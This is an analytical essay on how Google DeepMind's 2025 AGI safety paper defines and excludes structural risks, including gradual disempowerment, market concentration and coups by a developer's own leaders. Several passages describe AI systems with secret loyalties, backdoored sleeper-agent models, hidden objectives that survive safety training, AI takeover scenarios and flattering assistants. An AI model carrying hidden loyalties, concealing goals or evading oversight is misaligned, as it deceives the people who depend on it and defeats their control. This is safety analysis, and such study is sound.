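*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, rough notes posted on the AI Alignment Forum, grants that wages may disappear but points out that human owners would still receive income from companies and other assets, and that governments could tax whatever the AI systems earned. The author therefore expects power to end up with a few owners and officials unless the AI systems are misaligned. He or she guesses that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment.

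Kulveit and colleagues had given a historical reason for doubt, which is that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite a strong starting position. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* added, in a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, that they had very little sense of what their own shares were doing. A critic replied that shareholders usually get the profits anyway. The critic seems right about the money, at least while courts enforce property rights, but most people don't own enough for this to be much comfort. The risk would still fall outside Google DeepMind's scope even if the critic is right, because power that concentrates slowly through markets would also be a structural risk.

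Other critics in that discussion expected aligned AI systems to warn people in time. One commenter, who was torn on the question, proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", which says that an AI system built to satisfy people's preferences won't supply wisdom they lack. For example, someone may prefer not to question a cherished belief or cause trouble, and an assistant that respects this is arguably aligned, even if the person ends up worse off. This is a persuasive argument against expecting warnings to come automatically. Developers seem to have some influence over the problem, since they could train assistants to give more weight to considered preferences than to hasty ones, but they would then be deciding which of their users' wishes count.

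In the notes on the Alignment Forum, the author tries to make the strongest case for the opposing view. In this scenario, people come to prefer AI systems that flatter them, companies stop selling truthful ones because they make the companies look bad, and eventually nobody hears a warning. The author found this more convincing than expected, but still less worrying than a deliberate seizure of power.

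Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the theory on sociological grounds. He objects that all its feedback loops make matters worse and that the people in it hardly fight back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers later attacked threshing machines. The professionals whom AI displaces may be better placed to organise than those workers were. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to follow different paths, whereas Kulveit and colleagues write of a "global and permanent" loss. His criticism is a good reason to doubt that there will be one smooth worldwide decline. It is a weaker reason for optimism, because he concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to help governments stop protests before they grow.

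### A bargaining model and two senses of alignment

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models the argument about dependence mathematically. Humans and AI divide a fixed stock of resources, and humans get a share x. Human welfare is 1 − e^(−sx), where s is how productive the resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had everything (x = 1) and s was 1. With AI, they need only a share of 1/s to be as well off as before, so if AI makes resources ten times as productive, a tenth is enough.

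How much humans can get depends on θ, the fraction of its full productivity that the AI would keep without human help. An AI that cares nothing for people gains from cooperating only if it keeps more than θ of the resources, which leaves less than 1 − θ for humans. At θ = 0.5, humans could get almost half, far more than the tenth they need. At θ = 0.92, they would get less than 8%, so even a peaceful agreement would leave them worse off than before AI. The AI's capability cancels out of this condition, but it matters indirectly because Mohseni assumes that more capable AI will need people less.

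Humans also have leverage if they can impose losses on the AI, but a given loss matters less as the AI's output grows. Once both kinds of leverage are gone, humans stay as well off as before only if the AI gives weight to their welfare. Mohseni adds that if versions of the AI that keep more for themselves would spread when unchecked, this alignment lasts only while someone reliably penalises misaligned versions, for instance a developer who retires them.

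The model supports Kulveit and colleagues on the value of being needed, and their critics on the importance of alignment. But Mohseni uses "alignment" to mean that the AI cares about the welfare of humans in general, whereas Shah and colleagues define misalignment in their 2025 paper by the developer's intent. An AI system could follow its developer's intent perfectly and still help to make most people dispensable. Shah and colleagues claim only that better alignment techniques will improve people's ability to implement solutions to structural risks. That is reasonable, but someone still has to choose to use the techniques for that purpose.

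Two further studies connect the loss of influence in society with individual users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks at how people use AI models in practice, suggests that workers will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If such teams are more efficient but produce work that reflects human values less well, the economy could drift away from those values while people still have jobs. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) formally models the central feedback loop in Kulveit and colleagues' argument. In the model, a person's reliance on AI advice changes over time, so even a system that can only give advice may gain influence.

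### Labour's share of income

The Alignment Forum notes propose leaving most of this work for later, because a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and capable AI systems to help them respond. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people's usual means of correcting mistakes will weaken during that time. If elections and strikes stop being effective before most people see a problem, its slowness won't help. Much therefore depends on whether anyone can measure people's loss of influence early.

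Kulveit and colleagues suggest labour's share of income as one indicator. Economists already track it, and the theory predicts that it will fall from its long-standing level of about 60% in the United States towards zero as AI replaces workers.

A fall in labour's share of income does not by itself show that AI is the cause, since profits can grow faster than pay for many reasons. It could also reflect a shift of income between people rather than disempowerment, because the rest of the income still goes largely to human owners, directly or through companies and governments. The share also measures income rather than influence, so it would not change if managers kept their salaries but approved whatever an AI system proposed.

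Wage levels could mislead people even more. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified projection in which wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse shortly before it is complete. They would therefore also measure AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. AI developers may hold some of the data needed, such as records of how businesses use their models.

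### Lock-in and other awkward examples

Two of the societal examples involve lock-in. Societies have often recovered from bad rulers and bad ideas, but in both examples they could lose the means to do so. Surveillance could help a dictatorship last, because a government that discovers every plot early and needs few human helpers has less to fear from revolts and coups. A shared assistant could fix people's values in place, because people who once consulted different friends, books or clergy would all hear much the same advice.

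The dictatorship example fits the paper's definitions poorly. Section 4.4 limits structural risks to harms that no human or AI system intends, but dictators generally do intend to stay in power. Companies may have developed the cameras and software for ordinary reasons, without anyone intending the conditions that made the dictatorship possible. But a hacker also benefits from conditions that nobody intended, and the paper still classes hacking as misuse.

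A shared assistant could cause harm that nobody intends, but this harm fails the counterfactual test because changing one system might prevent it. If everyone relied on a single assistant, its developer would have unusual power to help and could train the assistant to present several moral views or to encourage users to reach their own conclusions.

Harm to conscious AI systems doesn't have to come from interactions between several actors. If AI systems can suffer, a single company that mistreats a single system does harm, and it could stop by itself. The problem might become structural if competition led a whole industry to ignore the possibility of suffering, but Shah and colleagues don't describe it that way. They say only that consciousness would raise ethical questions about how to treat AI systems. They probably classify it as a structural risk because it fits the other three areas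 even less well.

These examples weaken the general claim that structural risks are much harder for a developer to address. The claim is convincing for gradual disempowerment and rivalry between armed states, but much less so for how a company treats its own models or what a dominant assistant tells its users about right and wrong.

### The absence of market concentration

The list doesn't include market concentration or monopoly, though an assistant on which everyone relies would have to dominate its market. In 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that "monopolistic markets" could follow if AI brings increasing returns to scale and so favours big companies. In the same sentence they named labour displacement and the erosion of privacy, and the 2025 list has similar entries on AI doing people's work and on surveillance. Market concentration would fit the paper's idea of a structural risk at least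 as well as dictatorship does, because it can develop slowly from the choices of many customers, investors and firms, and one customer who went elsewhere would change little.

The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which Shah and colleagues cite, lists market concentration and single points of failure among its "systemic risks". The concern is that if many banks and hospitals depend on the same few AI systems, one flaw could disrupt them all at once.

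*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* lists lower barriers to innovation among the possible benefits of AGI, which could let small organisations tackle problems that only large, well-funded institutions could handle before. It adds that costs and safety measures may limit this access. But it doesn't list the corresponding risk that the companies controlling AGI could pull further ahead of everyone else.

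The safeguards that Shah and colleagues propose rely on AI development being somewhat concentrated. In a passage that Mowshowitz highlighted, they assume that dangerous capabilities will arise in frontier models from centralised development. If anyone could assemble an equally dangerous system from parts that are easy to reproduce, restricting access to one company's model would achieve little. Having few developers may therefore make misuse easier to prevent while making everyone more dependent on those developers. This trade-off would have fit naturally in a list of structural risks.

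The omission may be innocent. Shah and colleagues call their list "some examples", and it also leaves out mass unemployment and environmental damage. They may have thought that a monopoly would rarely cause severe harm, although this can't be the whole reason, because the list includes a weaker sense of achievement. They do mention concentrated power under misuse, but only in the hands of a bad actor. The second *International AI Safety Report*, from February 2026, also has no separate section on market concentration among its systemic risks, which it divides into effects on labour markets and risks to human autonomy. Its writers had no AI products of their own to protect, so leaving the subject out is, by itself, little evidence of commercial bias.

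A ninth bullet point would also have placed no burden on Google, since the paper sets aside everything on the list. The omission is therefore weak evidence that the paper's boundary suits Google. But it leaves readers with an incomplete picture of what the paper excludes, and the missing risk is one that a large AI company would itself contribute to.

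## A developer's own power among the four areas

A company that dominates its market gains power over other people slowly, but the leaders of an AI company might also use their model to seize power quickly, for instance by having it help overthrow a government. The 2025 paper defines both misuse and misalignment as harm that goes against the developer's intent, so it is unclear where harm that the developer intends would belong among the four areas.

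### Power outside the list of structural risks

Apart from the examples in Section 4.4, the paper discusses people's power over one another mainly under misuse. Shah and colleagues note that social norms, laws, police forces and armies help prevent deliberate severe harm by stopping some attacks and deterring others with the threat of prison. AI could weaken these protections by giving more people the means to do great damage, by helping attackers to hide, and by developing faster than defences can adapt. It could also automate work for which attackers now need helpers, so that a person who can use one car as a weapon today might in future be able to use a fleet. The paper's warning about concentrated power follows from this last danger.

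That warning doesn't exempt the company that built the system, but the safeguards that follow and the examples of misuse deal mostly with customers and thieves. In one example, bad actors use cheap political persuasion to destabilise a democracy, but the paper doesn't discuss whether a developer might do the same.

Elsewhere in the paper, the one seeking power is usually an AI system. The authors are most concerned about a system that hides a long-term goal of its own and deliberately disempowers people to achieve it. In one passage, they imagine AI systems "guiding or steering" companies and even nations. They worry that blocking such a system's actions could also do harm, just as cutting off a self-driving car's software is not enough when the car is heading for a wall. They don't discuss who would give the system its instructions.

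Their training methods also leave open who controls the AI. Shah and colleagues want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that they accept correction from their developers or users and help to keep them in control. This is a sensible protection against a system with bad goals, but a corrigible system might also obey a developer with bad goals unless its training gave it some reason to refuse. They say that their techniques can align models to "arbitrary training targets". They present this as a help to regulators, who could then tell companies what to aim for, but the target could also be loyalty to one person.

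### Five routes to power

The table sorts five invented cases by the paper's definitions.

| How someone gains power | Area of risk | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider uses a company's model to carry out a coup | Misuse | The user intends the harm and the company does not |
| An employee secretly does the same, against company policy | Misuse, and also misalignment if the employee alters the model's goals | The company's policy still expresses the developer's intent |
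| The company's leaders direct their own model to seize power | None | The developer intends the harm |
| A government orders the company to help it seize power | None if the company willingly agrees; misuse if the government takes the model by force | Whether the company intends what it helps to do |
| A company comes to dominate by selling better products | Structural risk, in most versions | The harm is slow and nobody need intend it |

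The outsider is a clear case of misuse. The employee is nearly as clear, because Shah and colleagues count instructing, modifying and deploying a model as ways of using it. If the employee secretly trained the model to be loyal to him, it might later cause harm without further orders. The model would then also be misaligned, because it would be acting for reasons the company would not endorse.

Suppose instead that a chief executive and a few colleagues, who together have full authority over the company, tell its best model to help them take over the government. They are users who intend harm, but this isn't misuse as the paper defines it, because misuse must also go against the developer's intent, and they decide what the developer intends. The model may know that it is causing harm, but it isn't misaligned under the paper's definition because it is doing what its developer wants.

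The coup is not a mistake either, even if the model does not realise what it is doing. The leaders might split their plan into tasks that each look harmless, as Shah and colleagues expect malicious users to do, and the model would then cause harm unknowingly. But the definition of a mistake requires consequences that the developer did not intend, and the leaders intend the harm.

The remaining area, structural risks, does not cover a planned coup under the definition in Section 4.4, because a planned coup is intentional. It also fails the counterfactual test in the summary, because the chief executive could have prevented it by not attempting it. The summary's test would give a different result if the leaders of several companies each tried to seize power for fear that a rival would do it first, because one leader's restraint might then change little. Section 4.4 would still exclude that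 case because the leaders act on purpose.

The paper's threshold for severe harm does not explain the gap either. A coup happens at a particular time, so it is an incident in the ordinary sense. A lasting dictatorship in a powerful country could also plausibly harm humanity as a whole.

The gap comes from the words about the developer's intent. Shah and colleagues call their definition of misuse similar to the definition of "malicious use" that Miles Brundage and others proposed in 2018. The 2018 definition covers any individual or organisation that deploys AI to undermine the security of others. It makes no exception for the developer, so it would include a coup by the developer's leaders. The two definitions give much the same result for outsiders, which may be why Shah and colleagues did not comment on the difference.

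The paper's wording for misalignment also varies. In the section on oversight, a system is misaligned if it does harm for reasons that "the designer/user would not endorse". If the user's objection is enough, this definition would cover a model that a company sold to an army but kept secretly loyal to the company's chief executive. This reading narrows the gap, but it would do little to protect the army, because the developer carries out most of the training, testing and monitoring that the paper recommends to address misalignment.

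The government's order is harder to classify. If the company willingly agrees, the case resembles a coup by the company's own leaders. If officials seize the weights and use the model over the company's objections, they are misusing it. A company might also dislike the plan but obey because refusal would mean prison or closure. It would then foresee the harm without wanting it, and the paper does not settle whether that counts as intending the harm. Calling this case misuse would make little practical difference, since the company would have switched off its safeguards against misuse to comply.

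Market dominance usually fits the paper's idea of a structural risk, even if the company wants to dominate, as long as it does not intend to harm anyone. It fits less well if the company has no close rivals, because its chief executive might then be able to prevent the harm by sharing the technology.

### How leaders might seize power

The most detailed account of a seizure of power with AI is *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025). It appeared in the same month as Google DeepMind's paper, so Shah and colleagues had little chance to respond to it. But the general worry was older, and they cite work from 2023 in their remark about bad actors needing fewer helpers.

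An interview with Davidson, *46 – Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025), opens with how to stage a coup without AI. A person who wants to take over a country today needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to keep the government running and workers to turn up, and any of them may refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check by replacing these people with systems that obey one leader. They are most concerned about armed forces, where robots and drones might replace soldiers who would have disobeyed an illegal order.

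The same could happen inside an AI company. Today, a chief executive planning a coup would need engineers, and one of them might refuse or go to the press. Shah and colleagues expect that AI will eventually have to do "the vast majority of the cognitive labor relevant to AI safety", because human researchers could not keep up. That is a good reason, but relying on AI for this work would also leave fewer employees who could notice their leaders misusing the company's models.

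Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also describe secret loyalties. A model might appear to serve its users and obey the law while working for one person. If it helped design later models, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and an army or a ministry could eventually be using systems loyal to that person. Shah and colleagues likewise expect earlier AI systems to help align later ones. They hope that an aligned model will "try its best" at this, but that is reassuring only if the first model is loyal to the right people.

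Two experiments that Shah and colleagues describe make secret loyalties more plausible. In the first, Evan Hubinger and others trained coding models to insert security flaws whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024. The models kept doing this even after standard training to be helpful, honest and harmless. Samuel Marks and others later trained a model to have a hidden objective and not to reveal it, then asked several teams to find the objective. The teams that succeeded relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed.

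The hidden behaviour in these experiments was much simpler than helping with a coup, which would require a model to recognise useful opportunities in many settings and behave normally in all the others. Still, the experiments show that a developer can give a model a hidden purpose, and that ordinary safety training may not remove it. They also suggest that detecting such a purpose depends on access to the training data. A developer could check its own model for a loyalty added by a rogue employee, but an army that bought the model would usually have to trust the developer.

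The report's remaining route is exclusive access. Few organisations can build the most capable models, and a small group of leaders at one of them might keep the best model for themselves, perhaps in the name of security. They could then use it to design weapons, plan strategy or break into military computers while everyone else had weaker models.

How large a developer's advantage could become depends partly on whether AI speeds up its own development. Shah and colleagues discuss this using r, a measure of the returns to research. It is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. If AI systems did all the research on a fixed number of computers, more efficient software would allow more research, and progress would keep accelerating if r were above 1. The best data come from computer chess, where one estimate of r is 0.83, with a standard error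 of 0.15. For several other kinds of software, the median estimate is above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin.

These figures don't settle the question, and the calculation ignores the computing power that experiments need, which would slow progress. The authors still think runaway acceleration is plausible enough to plan for. If it happened, a company a few months ahead of its rivals might briefly have a far more capable model than theirs. The paper treats this possibility mainly as a reason for safety research to move quickly, but such a lead would also give whoever controlled the company an unusual opportunity.

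### Doubts about the coup scenario

*AI-Enabled Coups* makes demanding assumptions. It concentrates on AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and cyberattacks, a higher bar than the level of AGI that DeepMind's paper uses as an illustration. The plotters' rivals would also need to fall far enough behind, or fail to notice the plot in time. If three companies had similar models and one backed a coup, the other two could help the government defend itself. Secret loyalties would have to survive inspection by armies that have good reason to distrust their suppliers. These obstacles make a coup less likely, but most depend on competition and outside checks, which a company's leaders could try to weaken.

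Readers discussing the report on the forum LessWrong disagreed about how much good it would do to prevent such coups. If humans did not take over, a misaligned AI system might do so instead. Suppose that without coups there is a 20% chance of an AI takeover and an 80% chance of no takeover. If human coups then succeeded in a tenth of all futures and displaced the other two outcomes in proportion, their chances would fall to 18% and 72%. Preventing the coups would raise the chance of no takeover by 8 percentage points and the chance of an AI takeover by 2.

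One commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* rejected the assumption that human coups displace AI takeover and no takeover in proportion to how likely each is. If AI systems conquered a country and then handed power to the person who had told them to, alignment would seem to be working. An AI takeover would therefore have been unlikely in those futures, and most would have had no takeover without the coup. The commenter added that an attempted coup could itself let a misaligned system take over, because the plotters would have to trust their AI and could not easily use other people to control it.

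A coup by a developer's leaders is relevant to Shah and colleagues' paper even if the paper covers only misuse and misalignment, because the plotters would want to avoid one of its safeguards against misalignment. That safeguard sends an AI system's most suspicious actions to a person or a stronger system for review, and an honest reviewer would discover the coup. Without that review, the plotters would have less protection if the model turned out to have goals of its own.

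### Possible defences of the gap

Shah and colleagues say that their four areas are not exhaustive, so it is not a logical error that harm intended by a developer fits none of them. That disclaimer is less satisfying as an account of scope, because they tell readers about their other main omissions and usually give a reason. They explain why they leave out mistakes, structural risks, governance, superintelligence and research that would take many years to produce results, but they do not mention harm that a developer intends.

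A defender could also argue that "the developer" means the company rather than its chief executive. A chief executive who plotted a coup would be defying the company's rules and probably its board, which would make him an insider misusing its model, like the rogue employee. This argument works as long as somebody else has the authority to say what the company wants, so it fails if the board supports the plot or the chief executive can rewrite the rules. Shah and colleagues don't define "developer", and the word is especially ambiguous when a laboratory has a parent company, which might give the order itself.

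Even where the argument succeeds, it changes how the risk is classified more than how well people are protected from it. The staff who vet users and investigate suspicious activity normally work for the chief executive. They can block a customer, but if they blocked the chief executive, he could fire and replace them.

The paper's security measures address this problem better, because some of them restrict everyone in the company. Shah and colleagues recommend giving people access to model weights only while they need it. A dedicated team would monitor how each person uses that access. The model could also run inside protected hardware that keeps its weights encrypted and lets a user verify which software is running. A chief executive who wanted to copy the weights would then need help from several other people, any of whom might refuse or report the attempt.

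An insider who wants to misuse a model may not need its weights, since access through an ordinary internal interface could be enough if the model does not refuse to help. Training it to refuse harmful requests might stop him for a while, but a version without that training may already exist inside the company. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends testing for dangerous capabilities on models without safeguards that suppress them, because a thief could remove the safeguards. This is good practice for measuring danger, but it means that a few insiders would have a more compliant model than any customer. Controlling the weights also does not prevent the official release of a model with a secret loyalty.

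The most persuasive defence is that a company may assume its own good faith when it writes about safety. A research paper by the company's own staff would not deter leaders intent on overthrowing a government. Any dependable check on them would have to come from outside the company, such as from courts, regulators or independent auditors, and the authors had already left governance to others. It would also be odd to expect thirty employees to publish a plan for resisting their employer.

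Yet the paper does not assume good faith throughout the company. Its security section allows for untrustworthy employees, and its approach to misalignment considers that the company's own AI systems might act against it. It exempts only the leadership from suspicion, an exception other industries don't make. Companies hire outside auditors partly because managers sometimes falsify accounts, and few managers take the audit as an insult. Even if the current leaders act in good faith, the company may later change its leaders or owners while keeping its models and security systems.

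The assumption is even weaker in a paper meant to help set standards for other companies. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that one of them might race ahead without regard for safety. A reader at Google DeepMind may be sure that her own leaders would never attempt a coup, but can hardly be sure about the leaders of every rival. If the whole industry adopted the paper's definitions, no company's safety approach would have to consider that company's own leaders.

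The wording may have an innocent explanation. Engineers need some standard for deciding whether an AI system has gone wrong, and the developer's intent is a natural one. That explains the definition of misalignment better than the definition of misuse, because an older wording for misuse was available that did not depend on the developer's wishes. Although the older wording would have given Google DeepMind's researchers no power over their leaders, it would have obliged them to say that their safeguards against misuse don't work when the developer misuses the model, and that somebody outside the company would have to provide others.

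## The paper's reasons for leaving structural risks out

Shah and colleagues give three reasons for leaving structural risks out of their 2025 paper:

- Structural risks vary widely, and each often needs its own approach.
- They are much harder for a developer to address, because they often require new norms or institutions.
- What counts as a solution may be a political question for many parties.

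Three other remarks make the exclusion look safer, although the authors don't present them as reasons:

- The causes work slowly enough to leave, in principle, plenty of time to counteract them.
- The harms may not be severe enough for a paper about severe harm.
- Better alignment techniques will help people to deal with structural risks anyway.

These points amount to a division of labour in which a technical team at one company works on problems where a single method covers many cases, and leaves problems that need public authority to those who have it. This is sensible in outline, but not every point clearly holds for structural risks, and the same points might also rule out some of the work the paper includes.

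### Separate approaches for separate risks

The paper's examples support the claim that structural risks vary widely. Helping lonely people rely less on AI companions would not help a government identify who had attacked its power stations, and neither would settle whether an AI system can suffer. With misuse, by contrast, the same few steps protect against many kinds of attack. Shah and colleagues look for approaches that "generalize across capabilities", and a team with limited staff can probably prevent more harm with such approaches.

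Yet addressing misuse also takes a lot of work that applies to only one danger. To test whether a model could help an amateur build a biological weapon, researchers have to decide which weapons matter and how much help would be meaningful. The authors write that questions like these take "an enormous amount of threat modeling". Nobody can ethically run the real experiment, so researchers use substitutes, such as a multiple-choice test on how to make a pathogen. Little of this work applies to cyberattacks. The main overlap is in the response, since a developer can restrict and monitor access to either capability.

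Structural risks may have common responses too, although not technical ones. Mowshowitz wanted the paper to say more about tragedies of the commons, in which many people overuse something they share, and about harm to outsiders. In his example, every AI system does a tiny amount of ecological damage, and together they make the Earth uninhabitable. Governments already use taxes and quotas against many such problems, from air pollution to overfishing. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that some social measures would reduce the dangers of both misuse and misaligned AI. They suggest slowing the race among developers, requiring outside risk assessments before a release, and clarifying who is liable for harm.

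The claim about separate approaches is therefore more convincing for technical remedies than for remedies in general. Shah and colleagues say only that a single *technical* solution is unlikely. But the variety of structural risks doesn't explain why they left them all out instead of choosing one or two that a technical team could study. They might reasonably have judged that none deserved as much effort as misalignment, but they don't make that comparison.

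### New norms and institutions

A company can't pass laws, set up a regulator or make its competitors act carefully. Shah and colleagues point out that if an incautious developer races ahead, "restraint from other developers may not accomplish very much". For instance, if one company is careful while five others race, its care might remove only about a sixth of the avoidable risk.

The same difficulty affects misuse, which the paper keeps in scope. The paper calls it "key that all frontier developers implement the necessary mitigations", because an adversary can otherwise switch to a less secure system. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models and only one refuses to help with weapons. An attacker can use any of the other four, so that company's refusal achieves almost nothing by itself. If the test is what one developer can achieve alone, misuse could fit the paper less well than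 a race in which each company adds to the total risk.

A defender of the paper's scope can reply that AI companies rarely have equally capable models. The company with the most capable model may be the only source of a dangerous capability for some months, and its safeguards protect everyone during that time. It can also complete its own part of the work by building a filter, showing that it works and publishing the method. Establishing a norm then only means persuading other companies to adopt a method that already exists. Nobody yet knows what work a single company could complete to help prevent gradual disempowerment.

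This is a good reason to treat the two areas differently, but it isn't the reason Shah and colleagues give. Both areas need norms, though people know much better what a norm against misuse should require. The authors even hope their paper will help to build "broad consensus on appropriate standards and best practices". For misuse, they do the technical work and leave governance to others. They could have divided structural risks in the same way, but they set the whole area aside, saying only that their technical work will also be relevant to it.

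Samuel Albanie, one of the paper's authors, described its limits slightly differently in a 2025 interview with Filan, *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*. When Filan asked about AI systems that get dangerous information from other AI systems, Albanie said the paper leaves this subject out, although people are thinking about it a lot. He added that the approach doesn't explicitly handle harm that builds up piecemeal across many actors, perhaps across different AI developers. If an attacker got a third of a plan from each of three companies' models, each company might see too little of the plan to recognise the misuse.

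Albanie's answer fits a scope limited to what one developer can do about its own systems. That limit would apply to any developer, and to misuse and structural risks alike. It is easier to defend than the claim about norms, which treats two areas differently although they share the same difficulty. But it would not exclude every structural risk, since a company can decide for itself how its companion app treats lonely users.

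### Legal limits on joint action

Companies that try to create norms together may also get into legal trouble. Antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors, and on 18 September 2026 a group of subscribers used it to sue four leading AI developers, including Google. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported that the plaintiffs, who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, claim the companies agreed to slow AI development, which would make their subscriptions less valuable.

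According to the complaint, most of the coordination took place in public on a single day. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing AI progress for safety. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI, and Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, all replied in agreement. The plaintiffs also cite a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work and asked governments to support a global effort.

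Amodei had foreseen the legal problem. He wrote that it would help if the US government mediated talks among the labs or at least enabled them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that safety work did not need to wait for an antitrust waiver.

The lawsuit supports the view that developers can't easily create norms by themselves, but it is weak evidence about the law because it contains allegations, not a ruling. A court might not regard an essay and three approving replies as an agreement. Still, the prospect of an expensive case could discourage companies from talking to one another. Regulators could remove some of the difficulty without a change in the law by issuing guidance on which kinds of cooperation are safe.

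The legal argument also covers only one kind of action. Huamani reported that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also don't object to companies asking Congress, the White House or a government agency for regulation. A developer that wanted to reduce structural risks could therefore do both without provoking this complaint.

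Antitrust law could also affect work on misuse, because the standards that Shah and colleagues hope for would be agreements among competitors too. An agreement on how to keep terrorists from using a model seems much less likely to harm customers than an agreement to improve models more slowly. The legal risk therefore depends more on what the companies agree to do than on which of the four areas the agreement concerns. This risk helps explain why a developer might avoid a joint slowdown, but it doesn't justify leaving out structural risks as a whole.

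### Political questions

Companies also lack the legitimacy to settle some of these problems. Shah and colleagues worry that AI companions distract people from "more genuine pursuits and relationships", but a company that acted on this worry would have to decide which relationships are genuine. A company that tried to stop AI from fixing society's values in place might spread its own values in the process. Voters can't remove a research team that gets such questions wrong, as they can a legislature. Shah and colleagues similarly leave it to society to set the threshold for severe harm.

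Work on misuse involves political judgements too. A model that refused every request would be harmless but useless, so somebody at the company has to choose which requests it should refuse. The authors also want developers to show that the risk of misuse is "tolerably low" before they release a model, which leaves open how much risk is tolerable and to whom. They work on safeguards without waiting for society to answer, and they try to prevent severe harm even though they are uncertain about its exact threshold.

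The two cases do differ in how much people disagree. Almost everyone thinks that a model should not help a terrorist make a pathogen, and the disputes are about borderline requests, such as a student's question about how diseases spread. With structural risks, people may disagree about the goal itself. For example, some would welcome an economy in which AI did nearly all the work, while others would feel they had lost something important.

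The argument is therefore strong for companions, shared values and the future of work, but weaker for a permanent loss of human control, which few people would knowingly choose. Even where it is a good reason not to let a company decide the answer, the company's researchers could still study the question. A legislature deciding how much work the state should give to AI systems, for example, would benefit from knowing what those systems do when nobody checks them.

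### Mowshowitz's defence and other reactions

Mowshowitz gives the fullest outside defence of the exclusion, under the heading "That's Not My Department". He argues that not every problem can or should be Google's responsibility, and that this one document doesn't have to cover every problem that is. Google can identify other problems, he says, but is in no position to solve them, because "Google doesn't get to Do Governance". He therefore thinks Shah and colleagues did the virtuous thing by describing the whole problem and saying which parts they were working on.

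He defends the exclusion even though he considers structural risks serious. In a world with many superintelligent AI systems, he expects humans would by default soon stop making decisions and later cease to exist. He thinks this could happen even if every system faithfully did what its user asked. He thinks that if Google solved both misuse and misalignment, humanity would be in a much better position but would "still be on track to lose".

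His point about the document is hard to rebut. A company can divide its work among several teams and publications, so a gap in one technical paper doesn't show that the company neglects the subject. His point about governance is less complete because it leaves out the help that people who govern may need from a developer.

Mowshowitz is less forgiving about another limit on the paper's scope. Shah and colleagues concentrate on methods that developers can soon use and leave out research that might take many years. Mowshowitz would like universities to do the slower research, but he doubts that they have the speed, money or awareness of the situation, so he thinks Google would be "a great spot for such work". The same reasoning could apply to structural risks, since leaving a problem to others helps only if somebody capable takes it on. He doesn't make that connection, and he might answer that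 Google is good at research but has no special talent for designing institutions.

The press paid little attention to the exclusion. Nolan's Fortune article, *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*, quoted Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of AI, who called the paper an "admirable effort" but said that "much more is needed". He warned of unmatched social and political upheaval, which sounds like a structural risk, but his main complaint was that nobody knows how to control superhuman AI. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected that AGI is too loosely defined for scientists to evaluate it rigorously.

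A Google spokesperson told Nolan that taking AGI seriously meant "gaining international consensus on how best to manage and deploy AI". Google was therefore willing to say publicly that it had some part in creating norms. Its researchers had excluded structural risks partly because they require new norms, but the two positions are compatible because a company can take part in diplomacy without asking its engineers to do it.

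Safety researchers online mostly discussed amplified oversight. One commenter praised the approach, but thought safety at Google DeepMind depended more on whether its leaders would accept moderate costs than on the quality of the safety team's plans. Filan questioned Albanie closely about the paper's assumptions and its treatment of misuse, but didn't ask why it leaves structural risks out. So these early readers did little to test the paper's reasons for leaving them out.

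### Slow causes and fast research

Shah and colleagues write that the causes of structural risks extend over such long periods that "in principle there is plenty of time to counteract" them. Elsewhere in the paper, they plan for a runaway acceleration of AI research that would leave "very little calendar time" to notice problems and react.

The authors cite several forecasts of this acceleration. Tom Davidson's model gives a median estimate of only three years between AI that can automate 20% of human intellectual work, measured by its economic value, and AI that can automate nearly all of it. Another forecast gives a better than even chance that AI will produce at least a century of technological progress in a decade. According to a third, the world economy could plausibly be growing by more than 30% a year in 2045, a rate at which it would double in less than three years, compared with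 about 23 years at 3%. The authors treat acceleration as plausible but not certain, and they also cite sceptics, including the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add no more than 0.9% to American output over ten years.

Suppose a country needs four years to notice a problem, debate it and pass a law. If AI capabilities double every year, the law passes after four doublings, when AI is 16 times as capable by whatever measure one uses. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before, the law passes after about seven doublings, when AI is roughly 128 times as capable. The law is much more out of date in the second case, even though the legislators worked at the same speed.

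The paper uses the phrase "plenty of time" to distinguish structural risks from mistakes, where a short series of outputs does the damage. This resolves part of the conflict, because a cause that takes three years is very slow by that standard, even if it is too fast for a parliament to respond to. The paper also says "in principle", which allows that people may not use the time they have.

The best way to reconcile the two passages is to distinguish the pace of AI research from the pace of adoption. A company might improve its models tenfold in a year, but hospitals, ministries and armies could still take many years to hand work over to them, because these institutions would have to renegotiate contracts, retrain staff and win the public's trust. Gradual disempowerment depends on how quickly people adopt AI, so its causes could still develop slowly even if research became very fast.

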